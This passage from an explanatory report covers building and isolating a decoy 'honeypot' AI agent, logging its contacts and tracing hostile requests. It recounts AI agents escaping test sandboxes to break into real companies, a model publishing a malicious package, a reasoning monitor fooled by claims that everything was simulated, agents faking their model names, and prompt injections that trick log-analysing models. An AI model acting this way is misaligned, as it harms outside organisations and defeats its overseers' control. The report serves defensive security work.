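If the file is a configuration file, the reply might contain a database address and an account name. An ordinary program, which the researchers call a virtual kernel, then checks that the reply suits the command, agrees with the recorded facts and leaks no secrets from the real environment. If the reply passes, the program records the new facts and uses them to answer later requests without the model. Otherwise, the attacker gets an error and nothing changes. The permitted items limit what one request can expose, so reading a configuration file may reveal a credential but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.

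Wang and colleagues tested the system with four attacker models on 15 web applications. Of the attackers' tool calls, 49.9% went to the decoy, and 89.5% of the successes they reported were based on evidence from the decoy. No attacker exploited a real target in three attempts. Like Honeyval's, these results come from attacks on decoy servers, not on decoy agents.

A successful injection would let the visitor steer the model's proposals, but the checking program would still vet them before anything was recorded as fact. The visitor might get absurd data and recognise the decoy. It might also extract information the model was given, and AgentSnare's model receives a profile of the real server so that its made-up data will fit. Leaving out such a profile would make vault safer but less convincing. The worst case is a supposedly simulated tool that actually works, such as a web search the owner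 added for realism, because the visitor could then use it.

Simulation also can't hide everything. Bridges and colleagues point out that a model can report a successful download or connection but can't produce the network traffic. A visitor that asks vault to send a file to a server the visitor controls can check whether the file arrives. Vault can pass that test only if it can really send files, and then an attacker who hijacked vault could use it to send files too. It is better for vault to reply that it doesn't offer transfers.

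A honeypot doesn't need a model to answer every request. *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake Linux computer that sorts commands into five levels, from F0 for reading information to F4 for changes such as deleting files or setting passwords. In the case study, the simplest commands went to Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a command line with fixed rules. A small local model handled the middle range, and a large cloud model handled F3 and F4. All three added to one shared record of the session. Across 29 pairs of commands in which the second depended on the first, sharing this record raised the rate of correct replies from between 14.9% and 79.3% to 100%.

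Saengtong and colleagues replayed 2,179 commands from recorded attacks. HydraPoT sent 531 of them to the cloud model and used 72.6% fewer cloud tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than a system that sent every command there. This reduced the cost from $1.98 to $0.54. HydraPoT's scores on six measures of similarity to a real computer's output were within 8% of the cloud-only system's. They left protection against prompt injection to future work.

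HydraPoT's router sends the commands with the greatest effect to its most capable model because they are the hardest to imitate. A honeypot agent could use the same kind of router but should send its riskiest requests to a script. For vault, these are requests to grant access or confirm an approval, where an unexpected answer could do the most damage. The model can handle small talk and requests to explain a question.

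### A conversation that grants nothing

How a honeypot asks for information can matter as much as what it asks for. In *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) diverted agents that were attacking an industrial controller to a fake one and tried to learn about them. In a preliminary test with 360 agents, three of four groups disclosed nothing genuine when asked directly about their identity, instructions or goal. The fourth group had a cover story. When the fake controller requested the same information through a diagnostic form or a device setting, between 48% and 98% of each group answered, including agents with orders to reveal nothing. According to the researchers, these orders concern speech, and an agent does not regard filling in a form as speech.

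This may work less well for vault. Agents use a controller by reading and writing numbers, but they exchange messages with a peer, so an order to keep quiet may also cover a peer's form. In Dell'Omo and Voltani's larger run, none of the agents warned about honeypots volunteered anything on the form before the switch to the fake controller. Still, a secrets service has ordinary reasons to ask who wants a password and why, and a form seems the natural way to ask.

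Suppose a hidden instruction in a support ticket tells the ticket agent to copy the customer database. The agent asks vault for a password. Vault replies that a request must include a ticket number, the tables needed and a reason. The agent gives ticket 4471, asks for every table and says it is writing a summary. Vault assigns the request a reference number, says it has not issued a password, and asks where the results will go. The agent names a storage address outside the company. Vault then asks who assigned the work, and the agent answers that the instructions came with the ticket. Vault says it cannot issue a password for this request and closes the task.

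A2A supports such an exchange because an agent can mark a task as waiting for more input from the client. Everything vault said was true. The request did have a number, and vault had issued nothing. Vault never promised a password or commented on the real ticket's contents. The log now includes an outside address that a single canned refusal would not have drawn out, although the agent may have invented it.

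The visitor could also have used the "reason" field to tell vault that it must confirm the approval of payment batch 12. A scripted vault would log this text as the reason and send its next question. A model that picks questions from a list might pick a strange one, and a model that writes its own replies might confirm the approval.

An honest ticket agent that needed one customer's record would answer the same questions and still not get it. This delays its owner's work, so vault should stop after a few questions even if the visitor would continue. The closing message can advise the agent to ask the person it works for, which is harmless to an honest agent and doesn't help an attacker.

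### Questions and counter-attacks

Some decoys do more than question an attacking agent. *Say Shibboleth* describes research systems that lead the agent to compromise its own operator's machine, or that run code there to collect information. Thinkst reports that Agent Provocateur has also persuaded agents to run code. This approach is appealing because code can collect real information from the agent's machine, whereas the agent can make up its answers.

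The main objection to letting a decoy break into a visitor's machine is that the defender doesn't know who owns it. If the visitor is a compromised insider or an honest agent that came by mistake, the machine probably belongs to the defender's own company. An outside attacker may be working from someone else's hijacked computer. In many countries, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime even in response to an attack. The decoy would also need tools that can do harm, and a visitor that took over the decoy might be able to use them against others.

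Even mild attempts to counter attackers can backfire. When Vero and colleagues told their decoys to try prompt injections on suspected AI attackers, the injections often failed. Detection of the decoys rose from 24% to 50%, and the average visit fell from 78.5 requests to 49.1. The models also put injections into their replies to harmless test requests, so honest agents would have received them too.

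The boundary is less clear when an agent must look something up to answer a question. Thinkst's decoy asks for the hardware address of the visitor's network card, and the visitor may run a command to find it. A workable rule is that vault may ask for facts the visitor can read without changing anything. It should never ask a visitor to download or run anything, change a setting or open a connection. It should also not ask for passwords or keys, because an honest agent might supply a real one.

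## How is a honeypot agent kept from doing harm?

A rule that vault may never run code or approve a payment holds only while vault's own program stays intact. Isolation has to work even if that program is compromised, and it must prevent three harms. A visitor that takes over vault could use its machine to reach real systems. Vault's invented data could enter an honest agent's work. A visitor could also delete or forge the records, and the owner would then learn nothing about the attackers.

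The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an execution environment cut off from real systems, data and networks. It limits what vault can reach if hijacked, but does little to contain invented data, which vault sends out in its ordinary replies.

### Layers of isolation

A sandbox has several layers, and each can fail separately. The table below is based on how the layers work, not on tests of decoy agents.

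| Layer | Harm it mainly addresses | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or virtual machine | Access to real systems | Only the network rules separate the visitor from the company |
| No real credentials | Access to real systems | The visitor can use the credential from anywhere, even after vault shuts down |
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Access to real systems | A hijacked vault can attack other machines, including outsiders' |
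| Simulated tools | Access to real systems | The visitor can run real commands, though still inside the sandbox |
| Limits on rate and cost | Loss of records in a flood of messages | The visitor can exhaust the budget or bury important entries |
| One-way channel for logs | Altered records | Only records kept elsewhere, such as the network's own, are reliable |
| Reset after each session | False output and lasting takeover | The next visitor meets a vault that an earlier one has changed |

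Some real credentials are easy to overlook. If the company signs vault's card, the signing key must stay on another machine. A cloud provider may attach an identity with real permissions to every new machine, and vault may need a key to pay for its language model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that when outside organisations test its models' hacking skills, the test environment may connect only to the model's interface, and the access keys must stay outside that environment.

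A honeypot agent can follow the same rule with a proxy, a program that forwards requests. Vault sends its prompt to the proxy, which adds the key and passes the prompt to one permitted address. Roh and colleagues confined the attacking agents in their experiments in a similar way and sent every other connection attempt to a machine that only logged it. A decoy with a local model needs no outbound connection. AgentSnare, for example, ran a small model on a single graphics card and answered a typical command in about 160 milliseconds, even with 32 sessions at once. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop vault from replying, because its replies travel over the connection the visitor opened.

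A local model also keeps costs down. Wang and colleagues estimate that one attack session would cost between $0.72 and $3.61 if AgentSnare used a leading commercial model. A daily spending limit of $20 would therefore cover 5 to 27 sessions. An attacker could use up the limit on purpose, so when vault reaches it, vault should switch to scripted replies and keep logging.

The log should be on another machine, where vault has permission to add entries but not to read, change or delete them. A visitor that controls vault can still send false entries or stop sending any, but it can't alter the earlier ones. A gateway that separately records vault's network traffic would help the owner notice false or missing entries. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth*, which include fake MCP and A2A services, are self-contained modules under central management, so an owner can shut down one suspect decoy without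 losing the others or their records.

A reset replaces vault's machine with a clean copy. This also keeps agents from using vault to leave text for later agents. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a shared environment can lead many agents astray at once.

But a reset clears only the decoy's memory. In 147 of Roh and colleagues' 176 recorded runs, ARTEX's tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those 147 runs the records came from an earlier attack on the same vulnerability. A visitor may likewise still have a password after vault's memory is cleared. Roh and colleagues filled in new fake values for every run. An owner who does this for every session can also tell which session a leaked value came from.

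### An invented figure in an honest agent's plan

Suppose the company has chosen the most capable version of vault, with simulated database tools. A planning agent needs the number of customer records to estimate next year's storage costs, so it finds vault in the directory and asks. Vault's model makes up the figure 48,000. The checking program finds no conflict with its recorded facts, and the planning agent uses the figure in its estimate.

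The real number is 12,000, so the company plans for about four times the storage it needs. A purchasing agent reads the estimate and requests a larger contract. By then, nothing in the document links the estimate to vault. This can happen even if every layer in the table works as intended.

Nobody has measured how often honest agents pass on a decoy's false data. The closest evidence comes from attacking agents. In 30 of 110 valid runs against applications with lures, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine, although it had been instructed to distrust convenient shortcuts. In five of those 30 runs, it called another item in the same report a decoy or trap. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the experiments captured the two agents' answers differently, so the gap is hard to interpret. Even an agent with a warning can evidently repeat false data, and an honest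 agent would probably have no warning.

The simplest remedy is for vault to refuse to give any figure. This keeps false data out of the plan but gives an attacker less reason to stay. A refusal can also lead a persistent agent to try elsewhere. Anthropic warns its testing partners that agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, and may go beyond the intended scope. This is another reason for vault to send the agent back to the person it works for.

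Vault could instead delay its answer, leaving the A2A task open while someone checks who is asking. This also keeps false data out, but the planning agent may hold up other agents while it waits. If nobody is on duty, the delay achieves nothing, so Vault needs to refuse the request after a set time.

Marking a honeypot's output makes the false information traceable without ending the deception. Wang and colleagues, for example, used tags to recognise AgentSnare's material in the attackers' claims of success. A company could keep a list of every value vault has issued and have its other systems check for them. This works well for a unique fake password but badly for a figure like 48,000, which may be correct somewhere else and can't be recognised once the planning agent multiplies it by a price. A visible label such as "simulated" would protect honest agents better, but it would also warn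 attackers.

The last option is to tell the visiting agent's owner what vault said. This lets the deception continue, but the owner can correct the plan only after the false figure has gone out. The company also needs a list of who is responsible for each agent, because A2A doesn't carry that information.

The best default is to refuse requests and send a notice after every contact. If vault gives out a fake value, it should be unique, on the company's list, and useless in any report, such as a password that opens nothing. Longer simulated sessions are safe for honest agents only if the company can reserve them for attackers.

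### Sending attackers to a copy

Gingerbread House, built by Roh and colleagues, tries to keep ordinary users away from its decoys. Before deployment, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads a web application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. Another designs lures for those places, such as fake pages and credentials. An automatic check rejects any decoy page whose address already exists in the real application, so ordinary users have little reason to visit one.

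A router then classifies each client as normal, suspect or confirmed. An attack pattern or a burst of errors makes a client suspect. A client becomes confirmed if it opens a decoy, uses a planted credential or attacks one of the predicted weak spots. From then on, the router sends all of that client's new requests to the isolated copy. The router follows fixed rules and does not use a language model during an attack.

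Without the defence, ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications in an existing benchmark and 15 of 20 in a new set not used in the design. With the defence, it compromised none, although only 31 of the 40 runs on the first set were valid. Its exploits still worked on the copy in 14 cases from the first set and 12 from the second, so the defence often diverted a successful attack to the copy without stopping it.

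The real application's safety depended on how quickly the router confirmed an attacker, as well as on the copy's isolation. On the first set, the router took a median of six requests and about 27 seconds to confirm ARTEX. In two of the 31 runs, attack requests reached the real application before then, but they failed. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking the same clients, so their results don't show that sending attackers to a copy is better than blocking them.

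The confirmation rule is a problem for a honeypot agent, because an honest agent that asks vault for a password will naturally try to use it. Use of a planted credential therefore can't confirm an attacker here. The router also never moves a client back, so a wrongly confirmed planning agent would receive false data for the rest of its work. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed a program that imitated ordinary browsing, but that program only followed links and did not log in, search or delegate tasks.

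AgentSnare leaves the real application open to the attacker and relies on more attractive bait. A proxy adds hints about a maintenance login to the application's responses, in places attackers routinely inspect. The login leads to the simulated computer. Wang and colleagues used their 60 pairs of attacking model and application to compare AgentSnare with 13 fixed decoys, with Cowrie, and with HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model to adapt its replies. Cowrie and HoneyLLMd used the same hints as AgentSnare.

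| Defence | Real targets exploited, of 60 | Attackers' tool calls that went to the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | None |
| 13 fixed decoys | 29 | Not measured |
| Cowrie | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

Besides the model, the program that keeps AgentSnare's facts consistent seems to matter. In a separate test, one attacker exploited four of 15 applications when a commercial model wrote each reply by itself, and one when the same model worked with the program.

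AgentSnare's zero is impressive, but the attackers could still reach the real target and kept sending it some requests. The defence worked by misdirecting their effort. The company's real agents would also remain reachable beside Vault, so although Vault can occupy an attacker for a while, the real secrets service still needs its own protection. Neither experiment involved decoy agents or honest peers.

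### Sandboxes that failed

In 2026, two leading AI companies found that agents had left environments meant to contain them. The agents were taking tests of hacking skill with fictional targets, a setup much like a high-interaction honeypot.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left it available. Neither of them had noticed the intrusions, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach.

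The first review missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August. That set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Until the reviews, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

OpenAI's sandbox failed in another way. The company had tested and validated it, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), but a shared service inside it, used for installing software, had access to the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, escaped the sandbox, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

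OpenAI had also left its monitors of the models' reasoning off for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also missed several earlier signs and failed to act on them. One team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but those who handled an outage of the shared service in July did not grasp its significance. They rebuilt the service, and within days agents had found new ways to the internet through it. Resetting a decoy restores the flaws it had before, so the owner has to find out how a visitor got in before putting vault back.

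The comparison with honeypot agents is limited because the agents under test ran inside the sandbox, whereas vault's visitors run elsewhere and send it messages. If vault only writes text, they have far less to exploit. The comparison fits best when a decoy runs its visitors' code, or when a visitor has hijacked a decoy whose model can use tools.

The incidents also show that fictional details can lead a model to attack real systems. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, setup instructions named a software package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it. A decoy that mentions an invented web address or package could create the same risk.

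Monitoring needs testing as well. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the package incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. Vault's monitor should therefore check network connections too, because a visitor's claims can't change a rule that blocks every unexpected address.

### Checks before deployment

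Roh and colleagues ran a four-part test before each set of ARTEX attacks. They confirmed that the agent could reach its language model only through the proxy, that it could reach the target, that it could not reach outside hosts, and that the system logged blocked attempts. The owner of a honeypot agent can adapt this test and add checks for the other two harms:

1. **Connections.** From inside vault's machine, try to reach the internet, the company's internal services and the cloud provider's identity service. Every attempt should fail and appear in a log outside the machine. Other agents should still be able to contact vault.
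2. **Credentials.** Search vault's files, settings and model instructions for real keys and company data. Confirm that each fake password fails on every real system and can't lock anyone's account.
3. **Names.** Make sure that no company, web address, account or software package in the bait belongs to someone else, and that nobody else can register it.
4. **Records.** From vault's machine, try to read, change and delete old log entries. Then stop the log and see whether anyone gets an alert.
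5. **Honest agents.** Give the company's own agents their usual tasks with vault in the directory, in a test copy of the network. Search everything they produce for values that vault supplied.
6. **Escape.** Let a capable agent examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to break out, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic advises doing this without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
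7. **Shutdown.** Decide who may switch vault off, and practise it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests, so passing shows only that the routes tried are closed. The connection test is quick enough to run after every reset, and the whole list is worth repeating whenever the company changes vault's model, tools or network.

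## What should be recorded, and what can the records reveal?

Even a well-protected log is useful only if vault records enough in it. An investigator may read it weeks later to find out who called, what the caller wanted and what vault answered. The findings may also have to convince the calling agent's owner, who has reasons to doubt them.

### One record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every A2A request with the caller's verified identity, the task, the skill and the outcome, among other fields. The IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds the chain of people and agents behind the request. A decoy's records need all these fields and the whole conversation, since conversation is all a decoy produces.

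The table also lists who supplies each field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

| Field | Contents | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | When the message arrived and its place in the log | The log server |
| Claimed identity | The name the visitor gives | The visitor |
| Authenticated identity | The account behind the request, or "none" | The company's login system |
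| Task identifier | A number shared by all messages in one task | Vault |
| Chain of delegation | The people and agents the visitor is acting for | The visitor, unless a signed token confirms it |
| Full message | The exact text, with its technical headers | The visitor |
| Requested action | The skill and its details, such as the database | Vault, from the message |
| Reply | The exact text vault sent back | Vault |
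| Version | The program, card and model in use at the time | The owner |

Logs can easily omit the details of a requested action. Zhao points out that another IETF draft requires logs to include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Such a log would show that somebody asked vault for a password, but not which database it was for.

Operators can also easily forget to record Vault's own replies. An early version of the MCP decoy in *Say Shibboleth* kept every request in full but not its own answers. If the replies come from a script, the script's version number may be enough to reconstruct them. But if a model writes them and they aren't recorded, nobody can later tell what question the visitor was answering.

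Here is a record of one message from the ticket agent, in a setup where vault requires the company's normal login:

```json
{
  "sequence": 212,
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:14:07Z",
  "claimed_identity": "ticket-agent",
  "authenticated_identity": "svc-tickets",
  "task_id": "vault-0093",
  "delegation_chain": {
    "claimed": ["planning-agent", "ticket-agent"],
    "signed_token": null
  },
  "message": "Ticket 4471. I need all customer tables for a report.",
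  "requested_action": {
    "skill": "issue_db_credential",
    "database": "customers",
    "tables": "all"
  },
  "reply": "I have not issued a credential. Where will you store the report?",
  "version": { "program": "1.4.2", "card": "1.4.2", "model": null },
  "previous_hash": "7c1e...",
  "hash": "b20f..."
}
```

The login system confirms only the account, svc-tickets. Everything else about the visitor, including the planning agent's part in the request, is the visitor's own claim.

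### Changes and gaps

The two hashes at the end make later changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In the system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and n is the sequence number. In a toy version with two-digit hashes, each hash is the last two digits of the record plus seven times the previous hash, starting from 0. The records 12, 30 and 45 then have the hashes 12, 14 and 43. If somebody changes 30 to 31, the correct hashes become 12, 15 and 50, so the stored hashes no longer match from the second record on.

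Finding another record with the same toy hash is easy, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping documents.

An intruder who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. If vault's owner does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log protected by its own operator still requires trust in that operator, so another organisation should hold the copy if outsiders will have to rely on the log.

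Hashes can't show that a record was false or missing from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. According to Zhao, a second log kept outside the harness exposed the changes in every run. These were coding agents, but the result should also apply to a hijacked vault, since a hash covers only what the program wrote. The gateway's separate record of vault's traffic can serve as the second log.

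Missing records are a bigger problem for showing that nobody contacted vault than for showing that someone did. One authentic record is enough to show that the ticket agent's account contacted vault, but an empty log is enough to show that nobody did only if a second log confirms that no messages arrived.

Vault's log can also reveal gaps in the visitor's own log. If the ticket agent's log has no entry for vault, the agent may have hidden the contact, or its harness may have failed to record it. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, had dropped tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. An investigator should rule out such a fault before treating the gap as evidence against the agent.

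### Who or what made contact

The safest conclusion is that a contact occurred, especially if the gateway's record agrees. Who made it is less certain. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail server shows an email from an agent's account that is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Record 212 likewise shows only that someone with the ticket agent's credentials wrote to vault.

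A visitor on an A2A network is probably an AI agent, but a human intruder can send A2A messages by hand. The name of the client software does little to distinguish the two. In one attack in *Say Shibboleth*, every request came from curl, a command-line tool that people also use. The writing speed was more revealing, because the visitor, Kimi K3, sent an original paragraph of about 60 words less than five seconds after its previous message. Reworr and Volkov's server also used timing, along with embedded prompts, to identify AI agents. A script can send stored text just as fast, so a quick and relevant answer to an unexpected question is better evidence than speed alone.

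### Which model and which harness

*Say Shibboleth* tests whether a decoy can identify the model and harness behind an attack without seeing the agent's internal messages. Its decoys offer something the attacker wants, but only if the attacker first behaves in ways that could help identify it. One decoy, which closely resembles vault, is a fake change desk that uses A2A and offers deployment keys. Its card requires every message to name the model that wrote it and the harness that sent it. The visitor must then write a change request in several parts, including a plan for undoing the change.

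Agents often give false model names. Across the three decoys that asked for a model name, 32% of runs included at least one false name, usually a retired model such as GPT-4o or a placeholder. In one run, Grok 4.6 used 69 differently written names in 123 connection attempts. The researchers therefore listed common false names and accepted the first well-formed name that was not on the list. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

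If there is no acceptable name, a classifier examines the visitor's writing. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and averages the results over all of the visitor's free text. This gives a list of numbers, f. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, which is the average of such lists from earlier attacks. The classifier picks the model for which

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

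is largest. Here μ is the average over all the earlier attacks, so subtracting it removes what the models' writing has in common. The cosine is 1 when the two lists differ from the average in exactly the same proportions.

The researchers tested 15 models with three general-purpose harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. Each combination attacked each decoy six times, with a task drawn at random from seven, such as stealing credentials or gaining access unnoticed. At the A2A desk, the classifier identified the right model in 90% of runs from declared names, 54% from writing alone, and 92% from the two together. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The combined figure stayed at 92% when the classifier had no training examples from the harness or the type of task in question. Across all three decoys, the classifier identified Grok 4.6 in every run but Hy3 in only 79%.

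Records can also reveal which harness an agent runs in, though the evidence is different. A fourth decoy asked no questions. It leaked three credentials in formats that different harnesses hide from their models, held one request open for 150 seconds, and gave the agent several checks that it could run at once or in turn. Rules based on which credential came back, when the harness stopped waiting, and whether the checks overlapped identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. Three of the failures were sessions of four to six requests, too short to contain any evidence the rules could use. Vault would often have the same problem, because it stops after a few questions.

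An attacker can also order its agent to lie about which model it is. The researchers told six models to give a specific false model name at the A2A desk, and the agents obeyed in 92% of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell to 8% because it relied on the false names. Writing alone identified the model correctly in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the order. The combined method's accuracy recovered to 79% when it ignored names for which it had no template. But all of the false names in this test belonged to models without templates. The method would presumably still misidentify an agent that gave the name of a model with a template.

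That repair also makes new models harder to identify. A declared name can identify a model the defender has never seen. In a small deployment on the internet, one decoy recorded an attack by DeepSeek V4.1, which was not among the 15. The writing classifier can only choose among the models in its reference set, so it will label an unknown model as the closest one in that set. Adding a model takes a few recorded attacks and no retraining, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing. The researchers did not measure accuracy on models they had left out.

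The A2A results are more relevant to honeypot agents than most decoy-server experiments are, but every visitor was instructed to attack. If the accuracy carried over to honest agents, a company could check whether a visitor with its ticket agent's credentials was running the model that agent is supposed to use. A mismatch might mean that someone else had the credentials. But with an error rate of 8%, about four of every 50 contacts by the company's own agents would seem to come from the wrong model, so a mismatch would justify little more than a closer look.

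### What the visitor wanted

The visitor's purpose is the hardest thing to infer, and asking the visitor doesn't settle it. One attacking agent gave Thinkst's decoy a nonexistent SSH key. It may have been lying, as Thinkst jokes, or it may have had no access to a key and made up something plausible because the decoy asked. Its answer shows that it was willing to respond, but doesn't establish that anything it said was true.

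Less than 50 seconds after its first request in *Say Shibboleth*, Kimi K3 similarly wrote that engineers had tested a database connection under simulated load and reviewed a board's approval. It had presumably made this up, because the decoy required a record of checks before releasing the keys.

Vault should therefore ask for facts that the company can look up elsewhere. The company can compare a username with its login records and a network card's address with its list of devices. An intruder on the same machine could also find the correct answers, so giving them doesn't prove that the visitor is honest. If an answer is wrong, it may be a lie, an invention or an outdated record, but in any of these cases the investigator shouldn't rely on the visitor's other answers.

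The visitor's request is usually better evidence than its stated reason. Suppose ticket 4471 turns out to be a complaint about a late parcel. The ticket agent needed one customer's record but asked for every table. That mismatch exists whatever the agent says, but it could have several explanations. Mishra and Sharad (2026) stress in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that records of who acted under whose authority do not show whether a deviation came from intent, error or manipulation. A mismatch is stronger evidence of compromise when honest agents rarely ask for too much.

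### Tracing a request to its source

The agent that contacts vault may only be passing on another agent's request. Suppose a mail agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to collect all customer data. It asks the planning agent for a customer report. The planning agent gives the job to the ticket agent, which asks vault for a password. Vault's authenticated record names only the ticket agent, the last of the three and possibly the most innocent. The investigator needs four logs to get back to the email:

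| Log | What it adds | Where the trail ends without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | The ticket agent's account requested a password in task vault-0093 | No alert, so no investigation |
| Ticket agent | It opened vault-0093 while working on task T-31, from the planning agent | The ticket agent |
| Planning agent | It created T-31 to complete task P-88, from the mail agent | The planning agent |
| Mail agent | It created P-88 after reading an email at 09:02 | The mail agent |

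Without the second log, the company might shut down the ticket agent while the mail agent kept reading hostile email. Every agent in the chain used its own valid identity, so no login check would have failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of multi-agent systems, in which each step can be authenticated even though nobody has preserved its connection to the original request.

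The logs also have to record which incoming task led to which outgoing request. Suppose the ticket agent was working for a billing agent at the same time, and its log lists both incoming tasks and the message to vault without linking them. The log would be the same whether the planning agent's task or the billing agent's task led to the message. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs and traces have this problem in general. Later analysis can't resolve the ambiguity, because the link was never recorded.

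Their solution is a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. A session number is not enough, because one delegation may involve several sessions after retries, and helper agents may start their own sessions. Kühlewind and Birkholz have a similar plan in which every record carries an identifier for the whole job and another for the event that led to that record.

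The ticket agent could still lie to vault about who sent it. A signed token can prevent this if each delegation adds a name and nobody can remove earlier ones. But the signatures would trace the request only as far as the mail agent. The person who wrote the email never had an account, so only the mail agent's record of what it read can reveal the source.

If an agent belongs to another company, the investigator may not be able to get its log or match its task numbers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that each organisation sign its own part of the log and that they all share a system of identities. This would require agreements that most companies probably don't have. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* includes tools for tracing failures through chains of delegation in its list of work the foundation still wants to fund.

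Sometimes the company has to follow the chain in the other direction, for instance to find every document that used vault's invented customer count. Liu and colleagues found that the protocols' own records showed what agents had advertised and exchanged but did not link a result to the agent that used it or to the final outcome. More detailed logging at each agent did not fix this by itself, so each agent also has to record which answers it relied on.

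### Private data and hostile text

An honest agent that contacts vault by mistake may include a customer's name, address or complaint in its message. The log then holds private data that the company never meant to collect, and deleting it could break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* stores the sensitive text in encrypted form and builds the chain from its hash, so the owner can later erase the text and the chain will still pass verification.

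The hash can reveal a short message. Someone who suspects that a message contained a particular phone number can hash the likely wording and compare the result with the stored hash. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random value to each message before hashing it, then erasing that value when the message is erased. Once an investigator has distinguished honest visits from unexplained ones, the owner can also delete Vault's records of the honest visits much sooner.

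The log may also contain prompt injections aimed at a model that analyses it. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often these succeed in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026). They created artificial security logs, added injections to the 120 malicious entries in each test, and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from a security administrator, did so in 68% of cases. When the task was to write a summary, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict of "benign" succeeded in 96% of cases.

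The strongest defence marked the log's contents as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed answers. It reduced the average success rate over all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. But false authority still worked in 33% of the labelling cases under that defence, compared with 15% when the contents were marked as untrusted but the model could answer freely. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and the logs were synthetic, so current rates may be quite different.

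Even without hostile text, models tend to overestimate the evidence in a log. Dai and colleagues had three models examine records of agents' work and mark which of the passages they cited rested on more than the agent's own word. The models overstated the share of such passages by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model that reads vault's log could easily treat the ticket agent's stated reason as established fact.

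Vault's alert should therefore go to a person before any model judges the contact. A model can still sort records by account, requested action and time, since the visitor can't enter free text in those fields. If the model also reads the messages, the company can let it raise a contact's priority but not lower the priority or close the case.

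## How often do AI agents interact with decoys?

No study seems to have counted how often ordinary agents on an A2A network contact a decoy like vault. The published rates are mostly for attacking agents that encountered fake servers, files or credentials, and they range from about one in a million to more than 95%. Much of the spread comes from the use of different denominators. One team divided by everything that reached a public server, another by complete attacks on a test system, and a third by pieces of bait in a questionnaire.

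The rates are therefore poor predictors of how often agents would contact vault. An attacking agent can open a suspicious file with little effort or risk, but to contact vault it has to choose a peer and message it, which reveals its presence. An agent that routinely delegates work may find this no harder than opening a file, so the rates could be too high or too low.

Some of the findings behind the rates should carry over better, because they depend little on the kind of decoy. An agent that already has what it needs has no strong reason to try a decoy, whether a file or a peer. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself, whichever kind of decoy triggers it.

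### AI agents on the open internet

For Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov set out to measure how many AI agents attack machines on the internet. They modified the honeypot software Cowrie to look like a vulnerable Linux server and ran it at ten addresses in several countries. They gave it sensitive-looking domain names, including one that suggested a government defence project, and had it listed on search engines that hackers use.

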